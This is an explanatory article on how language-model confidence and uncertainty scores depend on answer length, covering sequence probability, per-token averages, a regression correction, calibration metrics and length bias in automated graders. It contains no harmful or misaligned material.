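# Length and wording bias in language model confidence scores, and whether stepwise confidence estimation removes it

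## How confidence is scored and why length matters

A confidence score is a number meant to show how likely a language model's answer is to be correct. An uncertainty score is the reverse, so a higher number means the answer is less likely to be correct. Developers use these scores to decide which answers to show a user, which to withhold and which to have a person check. This only works if wrong answers get lower confidence scores than right ones. Many common scores also change with the length of the text, even when the chance that the answer is correct stays the same, which researchers call length bias.

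Whether a confidence score favours long or short answers depends on its formula, so a claim about length bias needs to specify how the score is calculated. An average over the words of an answer tends to rise as the answer gets longer, while the probability of the whole answer falls. A score that takes the lowest value in the text usually falls too. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, measured trends in both directions in the outputs of a single model.

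The problem has grown as models write more. A reasoning trace, the text a model produces while working towards its final answer, can run to thousands of words. In *Confidence over Time*, Mao, Venkat and colleagues (2026) argue that a single confidence score for such a long text comes to depend on verbosity and stylistic filler. They propose stepwise confidence instead, which gives each step, such as a sentence or a calculation, its own score and uses formulas of temporal logic to judge the sequence. This may not remove the dependence, because steps vary in length, traces vary in their number of steps, and somebody still has to choose a rule for combining the scores.

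### What the model's probabilities are probabilities of

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. At each position the network computes a number zⱼ, called a logit, for every token j in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that sum to one:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The software then picks one token, often by a random draw from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Every token in the finished answer thus comes with the probability the model gave it, given the question and everything written before it. Multiplying these numbers together gives the sequence probability:

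P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

No factor exceeds one, so an extra token can never raise the product.

Sequence probability measures how likely the model is to produce one exact wording, not how likely the answer is to be right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, illustrate the difference with a question about the first US president. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer, but the model divides its probability between them and every other paraphrase. Longer answers can be worded in more ways, which accounts for much of their low sequence probability. Kadavath and colleagues found that the model was well calibrated when it chose among lettered options and gave only a label such as "(B)", so paraphrase was not possible.

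### The families of score

Sequence probability is the oldest score and takes the least extra compute, since generation already produces the token probabilities. The most closely related scores are per-token averages, also called length-normalised scores. Mean log-probability is the sum of the log token probabilities divided by the number of tokens, n. Its exponential is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and perplexity is one over that geometric mean. Mean token entropy is the average, over all positions, of the entropy of the full token distribution, H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ. Entropy is near zero when one token has almost all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out, whichever token the software picks.

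Other methods do not use the token probabilities of the answer. Verbalised confidence is the number or phrase, such as "highly likely", that a model writes when asked how sure it is. It works with models whose owners do not release token probabilities, which was one reason Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) studied it in *Just Ask for Calibration*. In self-evaluation, the model is asked whether its own proposed answer is true or false, and the score is the probability it gives to the token "True". Kadavath and colleagues call this P(True). They found this task harder for models than judging multiple-choice options, because models tend to rate their own samples as plausible.

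Agreement across samples, often called self-consistency, requires the model to answer the same question five or ten times. The score is the share of runs that reach the same answer or, for free text, the average similarity between pairs of answers. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, point out that this method takes a lot of computation and gives a high score to a model that repeats one wrong answer.

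Some scores fit more than one family. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, one score starts from a stated confidence, takes the model's probabilities for the ten digits that could follow "0." and computes their expected value. This score is both verbalised and based on token probabilities, but the tokens are from the confidence statement, not the answer.

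The formulas for verbalised confidence, self-evaluation and agreement do not include length, but length can still affect the scores. Vashurin and colleagues note that measuring agreement on free text usually relies on a second model to judge similarity, often one trained on short texts, so its judgements become less reliable on long outputs.

### Product, mean and minimum

Suppose a question asks for a name, and the model answers with two tokens: a first name with probability 0.9 and a surname with probability 0.6. If it instead gives the same name in a sentence, "The name you are looking for is …", it adds eight tokens, including the full stop, each with probability 0.99. These are filler tokens, which are highly predictable and add little or nothing to the content. The name is as likely to be right as it was without them.

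| Rule | Name alone (2 tokens) | Name in a sentence (10 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Geometric mean | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The product falls slightly, because 0.99 to the eighth power is 0.92. Both means rise sharply, because eight of the ten values are now close to one. The rise can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second answer uses the same padded sentence but has a surname at 0.4 instead of 0.6. Its arithmetic mean is 0.92 and its geometric mean is 0.90, so both means rank it above the original name without padding, even though the original surname has a higher probability. Long padding causes the opposite error in the product. Forty filler tokens at 0.99 lower the original name's product to 0.36, the same score the name would get without padding if its surname were at 0.4.

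The product and the geometric mean can rank two answers differently only if the answers differ in length, because for answers of equal length the geometric mean is the same root of the product.

Real traces contain text even more predictable than this example. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, collected over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote on competition mathematics problems. About half the tokens had entropy below 0.01, which requires the top token to have a probability above 0.998, compared with 0.99 for the invented fillers. Only a fifth had entropy above 0.672. The most predictable tokens completed words, code or mathematical expressions, and the least predictable were words such as "however", "suppose" and "since", where the reasoning could branch. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path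 Deviation Monitoring* (2026) similarly reports that the lowest-entropy 60% of tokens add almost nothing to the total entropy. Average entropy is therefore a rough measure of the share of tokens that are transition words. If a model writes out its algebra more fully between the same number of transitions, average entropy falls.

The later parts of a long response can also raise its average log-probability, even if they contain no more filler than the early parts. In *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025), the average log-probability of a token rose by about 0.15 for every ten tokens past the twentieth.

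One obvious remedy is to weight tokens unequally. *MARS* (Bakman, Tao and colleagues, 2024) raises each token's probability to a power that depends partly on length and partly on meaning. It divides half the total weight equally among all tokens and the other half according to an estimate of how much the answer's meaning would change without each phrase. In the example above, if the meaning-based half falls entirely on the two tokens of the name, the score rises from 0.73 to 0.83, compared with 0.93 under the plain geometric mean. About half the inflation remains because the equally divided weight still counts the filler.

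The minimum seems to be the best rule in the table, but it still penalizes length. Padding leaves it at 0.60, and it ranks the shakier surname below the better one whatever surrounds them. The length penalty arises because each additional token or step is another chance for a low value to occur by accident, for instance at a "however" where several continuations would have served equally well. Suppose each step has an independent 2% chance of this. The chance that a trace of n steps contains at least one such step is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 10% for 5 steps and 64% for 50. A threshold on the minimum that wrongly flags one short trace in ten would therefore flag most of the long ones, even though their individual steps are no worse.

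### How to tell whether a score is any good

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers: of the answers scored 0.8, about 80% should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses this into one number. One sorts the N answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weights each gap by the number of answers nᵦ in the bin:

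ECE = Σᵦ (nᵦ / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

A lower expected calibration error (ECE) is better, but ECE values from different papers are not strictly comparable because the calculation varies. Hobelsberger and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers, and Tian and colleagues describe a squared gap.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring every score leaves AUROC unchanged but may make ECE much worse.

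The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The score reflects both calibration and ranking. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability.

These measures can disagree completely. Suppose a model gets 65% of its answers right and its confidence score is always 0.65. All answers land in one bin, where confidence and accuracy match, so the ECE is zero (near zero on a fresh sample). Yet the score cannot separate right answers from wrong ones, and its AUROC is exactly 0.5 with ties counted as half. The Brier score is 0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.23, which is only slightly better than the 0.25 from a constant score of 0.5. Tian and colleagues make the same objection to ECE, using the example of a system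 that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and reports 50% confidence each time.

Hobelsberger and colleagues asked Llama 3.2, a small open model with three billion parameters, to solve grade-school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K benchmark and state its confidence. Its stated confidence averaged 98.8%, but only 65% of its answers were right. The ECE was 0.335, roughly the gap between those two figures. The AUROC was 0.548, so the stated confidences held almost no information about which answers were wrong. Replacing them all with 65% would fix the calibration and lose almost nothing. Sequence probability reached an AUROC of 0.838 on the same benchmark. But Hobelsberger and colleagues had to clip the values and rescale them to between 0 and 1 before computing an ECE, because raw log-probabilities depend on length and are not comparable across questions.

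No family of confidence scores is best everywhere. Tian and colleagues found GPT-4's verbalised confidence better calibrated on trivia questions than an estimate based on repeated sampling, with an ECE of 0.024 against 0.078. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares three scores for an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice set of school science questions. Averaging the log-probability instead of summing it improved the Brier score from 0.582 to 0.427, and self-evaluation scored 0.360 or 0.370, depending on the prompt. All of these Brier scores are worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would get.

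Length bias can damage both calibration and ranking. If every answer is padded by the same amount, the scores shift together, which makes calibration worse but may leave the ranking intact. Ranking gets worse when the answers being compared differ in length.

### Where dividing by length comes from

Dividing a sequence's log-probability by its number of tokens began as a fix for machine translation. A translation system searches for the candidate with the highest sequence probability, and since every extra word lowers that probability, the search favors translations that stop too early. Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, widened the search of a Russian–English system from 10 candidates to 1,000. The outputs shrank from 90% of the reference length to 31%, and 37.3% of them were empty. BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, fell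 from 24.9 to 3.7. Dividing by length raised it to 25.3, and adding a fixed bonus for each word instead raised it to 25.7. Murray and Chiang credit the division to earlier translation systems, whose builders took the idea from work on audio chords.

In that setting, dividing by length was only used to choose between translations of one sentence. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, introduced its current use, comparing uncertainty across different inputs. They reasoned that a distribution over long sequences can have higher entropy than one over short sequences just because there is more to predict, so they replaced each total with a per-token rate, as is standard in information theory.

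Their tests supported dividing the uncertainty score by output length. They used the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how fast average quality improves as the most uncertain outputs are removed. A useless ranking scores 0 and a perfect one 100. With an ensemble (several models trained separately on the same task), dividing by length raised the ratio from 26.6 to 66.8 for transcripts of recorded meetings and from 30.7 to 46.6 for English–German news translation.

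In one test, however, dividing by length made detection worse, which is relevant to the choice between mean and minimum. Malinin and Gales fed French sentences to the English–German ensemble to see whether high uncertainty would reveal the unfamiliar language. The models often copied the French into their output with high confidence. The best measure of disagreement within the ensemble detected the French with an AUROC of 0.877 without dividing by length and 0.796 with it. Malinin and Gales suggest this is probably because a longer sentence is more likely to contain a token that fails to copy. The models disagree sharply at that token, but averaging over the whole sentence hides the disagreement.

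The per-token score also can't be read as a probability because, as Bakman and colleagues note, it doesn't correspond to any actual distribution over answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) uses raw sequence probabilities for tasks with short answers and length-normalised ones for tasks with long answers, where the raw values become very small. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it offers no guidance for a benchmark that mixes one-line and three-page answers.

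### Length that predicts error and length that only moves the score

Length can also be evidence about output quality, because harder problems tend to need longer work, and longer work has more places to go wrong. Vashurin and colleagues measured how quality, as well as confidence scores, varied with length. As outputs grew longer, translation quality stayed mostly flat, accuracy on GSM8K fell, and summary quality rose slightly. Translation quality stayed mostly flat because a translation's length follows the length of the source sentence, which has little to do with difficulty, so there is no good reason for its confidence score to change with length. On arithmetic, a score that ignored length altogether would lose useful information about accuracy.

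The two cases can produce identical scores. Suppose each step again has a 2% chance of a low value, but each low value now marks a real mistake that ruins the final answer. Then 10% of 5-step traces and 64% of 50-step traces are wrong, the same percentages as before. The minimum rule, which looked biased when the low values were accidents, is now right to tend to score longer traces lower, and a correction that removed its dependence on length would make it worse.

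*PiCSAR* (2025) chooses among several reasoning traces by adding the log-probability of each trace to the log-probability of the final answer given that trace. A variant divides the first term by the number of tokens to avoid penalising long reasoning unfairly. In the paper's own analysis, however, accuracy declines steadily as traces get longer, and correct traces cluster among the short and probable ones, so part of the penalty is justified. Only graded answers can show how much, by comparing the share that is correct at each length with the average score at that length.

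## Length trends in translation, summarisation and arithmetic

Vashurin and colleagues made that comparison on tasks whose answers vary naturally in length. They drew 2,000 random items from each of ten datasets. Eight come from the WMT14 and WMT19 translation competitions and involve translating Czech, German, French, Russian, Finnish or Lithuanian text into English. The other two are XSum, which involves summarising a BBC article in one sentence, and GSM8K, which covers arithmetic. They ran Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B on all ten datasets. They used EuroLLM 9B, a multilingual model for European languages, only for translation because its support for open-ended tasks is limited.

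They computed seven uncertainty scores, where a higher value means less certainty. Three are the negative log of the sequence probability, the log of perplexity, and mean token entropy. A fourth, TokenSAR, is an average of token log-probabilities that gives more weight to tokens whose removal would change the meaning. The other three need several sampled outputs: the average negative log-probability of the samples, the same average with each sample divided by its length, and the lack of word overlap between samples. For each score, they fitted a straight line against output length, with length rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The slope is therefore the change in the normalised score from the shortest output to the longest.

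### Opposite trends from the same outputs

These are the slopes for Llama 3.1. In the last row, which shows output quality, a positive slope means that longer outputs are better.

| | German–English (WMT14) | XSum | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | +0.45 | +0.14 | +0.42 |
| Perplexity | −0.08 | −0.26 | −0.11 |
| Mean token entropy | −0.11 | −0.28 | −0.10 |
| TokenSAR | −0.08 | −0.26 | −0.11 |
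| Lack of overlap between samples | +0.06 | +0.03 | +0.22 |
| Output quality | −0.03 | +0.06 | −0.28 |

Longer outputs look less certain by sequence probability but more certain by perplexity and mean token entropy, although both of those averages were meant to cancel the effect of length. In all 28 combinations of model and dataset, uncertainty rises with length under sequence probability and falls under mean token entropy. It also falls under perplexity in every combination, but on the Finnish data the trend is too weak to distinguish from zero for two of the three models.

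Longer outputs may contain a larger share of predictable tokens, which could explain this trend, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. The longer outputs answer different questions, which may be easier or harder, and are not padded versions of a fixed answer.

TokenSAR has almost the same slopes as perplexity, so weighting tokens by meaning did not remove the trend here. Overlap between samples has shallower slopes on translation and summarisation, and Vashurin and colleagues describe its trends as the smallest of all. On arithmetic, however, its slope is twice as steep as perplexity's for Llama and nearly three times as steep for Gemma. Some of this growing disagreement between samples may be justified, because accuracy falls with length on those problems.

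### How quality changes with length

On GSM8K, accuracy falls as length increases, with a slope of −0.28 for Llama and −0.19 for Gemma. Summary quality rises slightly with length (slopes of 0.06 and 0.13), perhaps because a longer summary covers more of the article.

Each type of score therefore changes with length in the right direction on one task. Sequence probability correctly falls as arithmetic answers get longer, and the per-token averages correctly rise as summaries get longer. On arithmetic, the per-token averages have the more dangerous error, because confidence rises with length while accuracy falls.

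Vashurin and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that translation quality is effectively independent of length. They graded translations with COMET, XComet and MetricX, three neural networks that predict how a human would rate a translation. They describe most of the slopes of quality against length as not statistically significant and the rest as small, but 47 of the 72 slopes in their results have p-values below 0.05. The slopes are small compared with those of sequence probability, which range from 0.20 to 0.63 on translation, but not compared with those of perplexity. For Llama on the WMT19 German data, the slope is −0.18 for quality as graded by COMET and −0.05 for perplexity. The sign of the slope can also depend on the metric used to grade quality. For EuroLLM's translations from Lithuanian, the slope is −0.03 with COMET and +0.16 with XComet.

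### Subtracting the trend

The correction, which gives the paper its name, is an ordinary regression. One takes a set of outputs with lengths L and uncertainty scores u, and fits the line

û = a·L + b, where a = cov(L, u) / var(L) and b = mean(u) − a × mean(L)

The corrected score is the residual, u − û, which measures how uncertain an output is compared with what is typical for its length. Because the line is fitted by least squares, the residuals have no linear relation to length in the data used for the fit. This version needs no graded answers, since the line is fitted using only scores and lengths.

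Where quality itself changes with length, Vashurin and colleagues fit a second line to quality, q̂ = d·L + g, and subtract that as well:

corrected score = u − û − q̂

The slope of the result against length is −d, so uncertainty now rises with length exactly as fast as quality falls. Estimating d requires quality labels, because the scores alone can't show how much of a trend is justified.

In a hypothetical example, four outputs of 20, 40, 60 and 80 tokens are scored by the log of perplexity. The line fitted to these scores is û = 0.50 − 0.002·L, where L is length in tokens, and labels show that accuracy follows q̂ = 0.90 − 0.002·L.

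| Tokens | Raw score u | Typical score û | Residual u − û | With quality trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.43 | 0.46 | −0.03 | −0.89 |
| 40 | 0.49 | 0.42 | +0.07 | −0.75 |
| 60 | 0.33 | 0.38 | −0.05 | −0.83 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.34 | +0.01 | −0.73 |

The 80-token output is the second most certain of the four by raw score. Its score of 0.35 is slightly high for its length, and the 20-token output's 0.43 is low for its length, so ranking by the residual swaps the two. If the task is translation and quality does not change with length, no further correction is needed. If the task is arithmetic and accuracy falls with length as assumed, the last column applies, and the longest output becomes the least certain.

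The corrected values are no longer probabilities, and only their order is meaningful. Turning them into calibrated confidences requires mapping them back to a 0–1 scale using graded answers. The formula with the quality trend also adds quality to uncertainty, which is measured in different units, so the ranking depends on how the two are scaled.

### What the correction gains

Vashurin and colleagues judged the scores by the prediction-rejection ratio, the measure Malinin and Gales used, but with 1 instead of 100 for a perfect ranking. It suits translation because it accepts graded quality, where AUROC needs each answer to be right or wrong. The ratio compares areas under the curve of average quality as one removes the most uncertain outputs first:

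PRR = (area for the score − area for random) / (area for perfect − area for random)

Suppose three translations have qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Removing the worst translation first each time raises the average quality of those remaining from 0.6 to 0.75 to 0.9, a total of 2.25. Random removal leaves it at 0.6 on average, a total of 1.8. A score that removes the 0.6 translation first and the 0.3 translation second gives averages of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, a total of 2.1. This is 0.3 above random, while perfect removal is 0.45 above random, so the score's ratio is 0.3 / 0.45, or 0.67. A ranking worse than random has a negative ratio.

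The next table shows the average change in this ratio after correction. The translation results use the label-free correction, and the summarisation and arithmetic results use the correction with the quality trend.

| Score | Translation (COMET) | Translation (MetricX) | XSum | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Perplexity | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
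| Mean token entropy | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| TokenSAR | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Lack of overlap between samples | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The correction improves sequence probability most on translation, where its length trend is steepest and least justified. The most extreme case is Llama's translation from Finnish, graded by XComet, where the ratio rises from 0.04 to 0.39. Mean token entropy still reaches 0.51 there without correction. On arithmetic, the correction doesn't improve sequence probability, because it already penalises long answers, but it improves the per-token averages considerably. Gemma's mean token entropy on GSM8K, for example, rises from 0.29 to 0.40. Overlap between samples scores 0.39, but it requires the model to answer each question several times.

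Some of the improvement on arithmetic may come from length alone, because adding the quality trend makes length part of the score, and length predicts error on GSM8K. Ranking answers by length, without an uncertainty score, would show how much, but the results don't include this baseline.

The differences are smaller between the best raw score and the best corrected one. On XSum, Llama's best ratio stays at 0.37 and Gemma's rises from 0.35 to 0.38. On GSM8K, Llama's rises from 0.36 to 0.40 and Gemma's from 0.39 to 0.40. Some individual scores get worse, such as overlap between samples, which drops from 0.46 to 0.40 for Llama on the WMT19 German data, graded by COMET.

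The label-free correction fails most consistently on translation from Finnish, where the best ratio under XComet falls by 0.02 or 0.03 for all three models. Vashurin and colleagues suggest that other sources of uncertainty may dominate in such cases. Their quality slopes point to a simpler explanation. XComet scores for translations from Finnish rise with length, so the matching rise in certainty in perplexity and mean token entropy was justified, and the correction removed it. COMET scores on the same data show no trend with length, and under that metric the correction does no harm. This explanation is incomplete, because XComet scores also rise with length on the WMT19 Russian data, where the correction helps every model.

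### One straight line for each task

Vashurin and colleagues tested the strong assumption that the length trend is linear by fitting quadratic and cubic curves to Llama's translation scores, and found no consistent improvement. For perplexity and mean token entropy, the quadratic was often much worse than the line. On the WMT14 Russian data, with COMET as the grader, mean token entropy has a ratio of 0.59 with the line and 0.48 with the quadratic. But for sequence probability, the quadratic matched or beat the line on all eight datasets under COMET. They did not test other curves on summaries or arithmetic, where the method also assumes that quality changes linearly with length.

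That second assumption may fail for long answers. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) models how the chance of a correct continuation changes as the preceding answer grows, and finds that a curve fits far better than a line. The effect of length also depends on how much of the preceding answer is correct, so a single slope can't represent it. The loss attributed to length is about 0.69 when all of the preceding answer is correct and about 0.23 when none of it is.

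The linear correction also leaves part of the trend when it is fitted on data for which it was not designed. On Llama's German translations, it brings the slope of sequence probability from 0.45 to zero, but reduces the slope of perplexity only from −0.14 to −0.06 and that of mean token entropy only from −0.18 to −0.07. Residuals have zero slope in the data used for the fit, so the remaining slopes probably reflect differences between those data and the test set.

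The line is also specific to one task. Perplexity falls about three times as steeply on summaries as on German translation, and the quality trend has opposite signs on summaries and arithmetic. A general-purpose assistant receives requests for all of these tasks, so its developer would have to identify the task before choosing a line. Getting labels is a smaller obstacle, since Vashurin and colleagues used 500 graded outputs, spread evenly across the range of lengths, and came within 0.01 of the ratios they obtained from the full training sample.

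*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) finds no recurring relationship between response length and the performance of uncertainty estimators on the only dataset it used with widely varying lengths. One attention-based score's performance improved from 0.50 to 0.77 across five length groups for one model but showed no such trend for another. However, responses within a group have similar lengths, so performance within each group is weak evidence about errors that arise from comparing a short response with a long one.

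Vashurin and colleagues doubt that a linear fit is enough for multi-step reasoning, where uncertainty may follow a different pattern in each phase. The first version of their paper raised the same doubt about dialogue. GSM8K answers are short compared with the traces of current reasoning models, and on harder mathematics, removing the effect of length can also remove the signal. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that the AUROC of a count of hedging words fell from 0.807 to 0.474 after residualising on length.

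### Translation metrics that penalise length

Networks trained to predict translation quality can acquire a length bias without using token probabilities. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested six metrics that score translations without a human reference. They took professionally corrected translations, which they treated as free of errors, and made passages of one to five consecutive segments from the same document. All six metrics scored the five-segment passages lower than the single segments in all ten language pairs. MetricX scores fell by between 4 and 8 points on a 100-point scale, where one minor error lowers the score by 4.

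A second experiment held the content fixed. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,759 pairs of translations of the same text, one shorter and one longer, that two professional annotators had independently judged equal in quality. For translations from English, MetricX scored the shorter version higher in 56.4% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected of an unbiased metric. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model prompted to find errors, scored it higher in only 40.6%. Wordier phrasing of the same content thus lowered some metrics' scores and raised others, whereas more content had lowered them all.

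The researchers traced MetricX's penalty on longer passages to its training data, in which long translations without errors are rare. Larger versions of the network were no less biased. Training MetricX to predict errors per unit of length reduced the penalty for passages of more than three segments. Dividing by length works here because human annotators' error counts, unlike the uncertainty in a model's tokens, grow roughly in proportion to length.

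Giving MetricX a reference translation weakened the bias but did not remove it. The remaining bias matters when judging the gains from the regression correction, because a grader with its own length trend can make a confidence score that also has one look better or worse than it is. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove this for AUROC in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. For Llama's translations from Czech, the ratio for raw sequence probability is 0.42 with COMET as the grader and 0.21 with MetricX. Correcting the score for length raises these ratios to 0.47 and 0.40, which narrows the gap between the graders by two-thirds.

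## When the grading of answers also depends on length

Testing a confidence score requires marking every answer right or wrong. For free text, another program usually does this by comparing each answer with a reference. Many papers call this grader a correctness function. AUROC then measures how well the score predicts the grader's marks. If long answers get low confidence and the grader also tends to mark correct long answers wrong, AUROC rises because the score predicts the grader's mistakes. Santilli and colleagues call this mutual bias.

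Few researchers check whether their grading depends on length. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Of these, 61 used automated graders, and only 14 of those 61 compared the grader with human judgement.

### A useless score that beats chance

Suppose a model gives 100 short answers and 100 long ones, and half of each group are correct. A confidence score assigns 0.8 to every short answer and 0.4 to every long one. Its true AUROC is 0.5, since length is unrelated to correctness here. The grader marks 30 of the 50 correct long answers wrong and grades the rest correctly.

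| | Marked right | Marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 50 | 50 |
| Long answers | 20 | 80 |

The measured AUROC compares every answer in the first column with every answer in the second, for a total of 70 × 130 = 9,100 pairs. In 4,000 of these pairs, the answer marked right is short and the other is long, so the score agrees with the grader. In another 4,100, both answers have the same length, so their scores tie and each pair counts as half. The measured AUROC is therefore (4,000 + 2,050) / 9,100, or 0.66. The opposite score, with 0.8 for long answers and 0.4 for short ones, is just as useless but has an AUROC of 0.34. If the 30 mistakes were split equally between short and long answers, both AUROCs would be 0.5.

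The useless score can even have a higher measured AUROC than a useful one. Suppose another score ignores length and has a true AUROC of 0.70. The same grader lowers its measured AUROC to 0.65.

### The formal result

That last figure comes from a formula that Santilli and colleagues derive for random grading errors. Let A be the true AUROC, p the share of answers marked right that really are right, and q the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. In a pair with one answer marked right and one marked wrong, both marks are accurate with probability pq, and the score then ranks the pair correctly with probability A. Both marks are mistaken with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), and the score then agrees with the grader with probability 1 − A. If just one mark is mistaken, the two answers are really both right or both wrong, so the score agrees half the time. Adding the cases and simplifying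 gives:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5) × (p + q − 1)

In the example, p is 1 and q is 100/130, so an AUROC of 0.70 becomes 0.65. The formula also holds when confidence scores tie, if each tie counts as half. Its main assumption is that the grader's mark is unrelated to the confidence score within the correct answers and within the incorrect ones. All AUROCs then move towards 0.5 by the same factor, and their ranking stays the same as long as p + q is above 1. With few answers, chance can still reorder AUROCs that are close together.

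Mutual bias breaks the main assumption. If the grader is more likely to pass a wrong answer when confidence is high, or to fail a right answer when confidence is low, the score agrees with the grader more often than the formula predicts. This raises the measured AUROC above the formula's value, but for a useful score that value is already below the true AUROC. A good score's measured AUROC can therefore still be too low when the grader is slightly biased, although Santilli and colleagues conclude that mutual bias makes the measured AUROC exceed the true one. For a useless score the formula gives 0.5, so any bias in its favour raises the measured AUROC above chance.

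### Why word overlap penalises long answers

ROUGE-L, a common grader, finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. Recall divides the length of that sequence by the length of the reference, and precision divides it by the length of the answer. The usual version, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "The capital of France is Paris" has a recall of 1, a precision of 1/6 and an F1 of 0.29. An answer of n words that contains a one-word reference has an F1 of 2/(n + 1). Four of the earlier papers listed by Santilli and colleagues used a pass mark of 0.5, so any such answer longer than three words would fail.

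Santilli and colleagues measured the effect on four open models with about seven billion parameters: Falcon, Qwen2.5 and two versions of Mistral. The models answered each question, drawn from TriviaQA, NQ-Open, SimpleQA or SQuAD, in one brief sentence. The researchers computed eight confidence scores, including sequence probability, perplexity, mean token entropy and entropy across repeated samples. Two were probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations to predict a grader's marks. They used answer length as a baseline.

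The study compared seven graders. Three count shared words, as ROUGE-L does. BERTScore and SentenceBERT compare embeddings, which are numerical representations of a text's meaning. The other two are model judges: AlignScore, which is trained to check factual consistency, and Qwen2.5-72B, a general language model prompted to compare the answer with the reference.

Four people judged each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B, 150 from each dataset except SQuAD. The table shows each grader's agreement with these human judges, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), and the rank correlation between the grader's marks and answer length.

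| Grader (pass mark) | Agreement with people | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1 (0.1) | 0.45–0.47 | −0.7 |
| ROUGE-L F1 (0.3) | 0.20–0.21 | −0.6 |
| ROUGE-L F1 (0.5) | 0.00 | −0.5 |
| BERTScore (0.8) | 0.13–0.16 | −0.7 |
| SentenceBERT (0.4) | 0.47–0.50 | −0.5 |
| ROUGE-L recall (1.0) | 0.71–0.75 | 0.0 |
| AlignScore (0.5) | 0.82–0.87 | −0.1 |
| Prompted Qwen2.5-72B | 0.80–0.85 | 0.0 |

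The people agreed with each other at 0.83 to 0.86, so the two model judges did about as well as another person. Lowering the ROUGE-L pass mark helps, but no single value works best on every dataset. A pass mark of 0.1 matches people's grades better on TriviaQA, and 0.3 matches them better on SimpleQA.

As in the translation and summarisation tests, confidence fell with length under sequence probability (a correlation of −0.9) and rose under perplexity (+0.3). A grader that fails long answers therefore makes sequence probability look better than perplexity. Under the word-overlap and embedding graders, answer length, used alone as a confidence score, was competitive with the real scores, but under the model judges it ranked last. A confidence score trained on a grader's marks can also pick up the grader's length bias. The probe trained on ROUGE-L marks had a correlation of −0.7 with length,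 compared with 0.0 for the probe trained on a model judge's marks.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows how much the choice of grader can change the result. For Mistral 7B on NQ-Open, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE-L as the grader and 0.584 with GPT-4o mini as the judge. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two figures were almost equal (0.709 and 0.700). In a separate test on Mistral's answers, repeating the same sentences four times raised the AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964, although the repetition added no information.

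Researchers can also manipulate the results through their choice of grader. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) picked, for each of 14 scores, the grader that made that score look best. Perplexity then ranked in the top three in 44% of tests, up from 13% under an average of several model judges. Answer length, used by itself as a score, rose from 31% to 56%.

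### Are model judges neutral about length?

Santilli and colleagues recommend a model judge because it makes few mistakes, and these are almost unrelated to answer length. ROUGE-L recall doesn't depend on answer length either, but it matches human marks less closely, and a model could exploit it by listing several candidate answers. They advise checking any judge against human marks before using it on a new task. Their own check covered single sentences from one small model, and annotators had instructions to accept extra detail.

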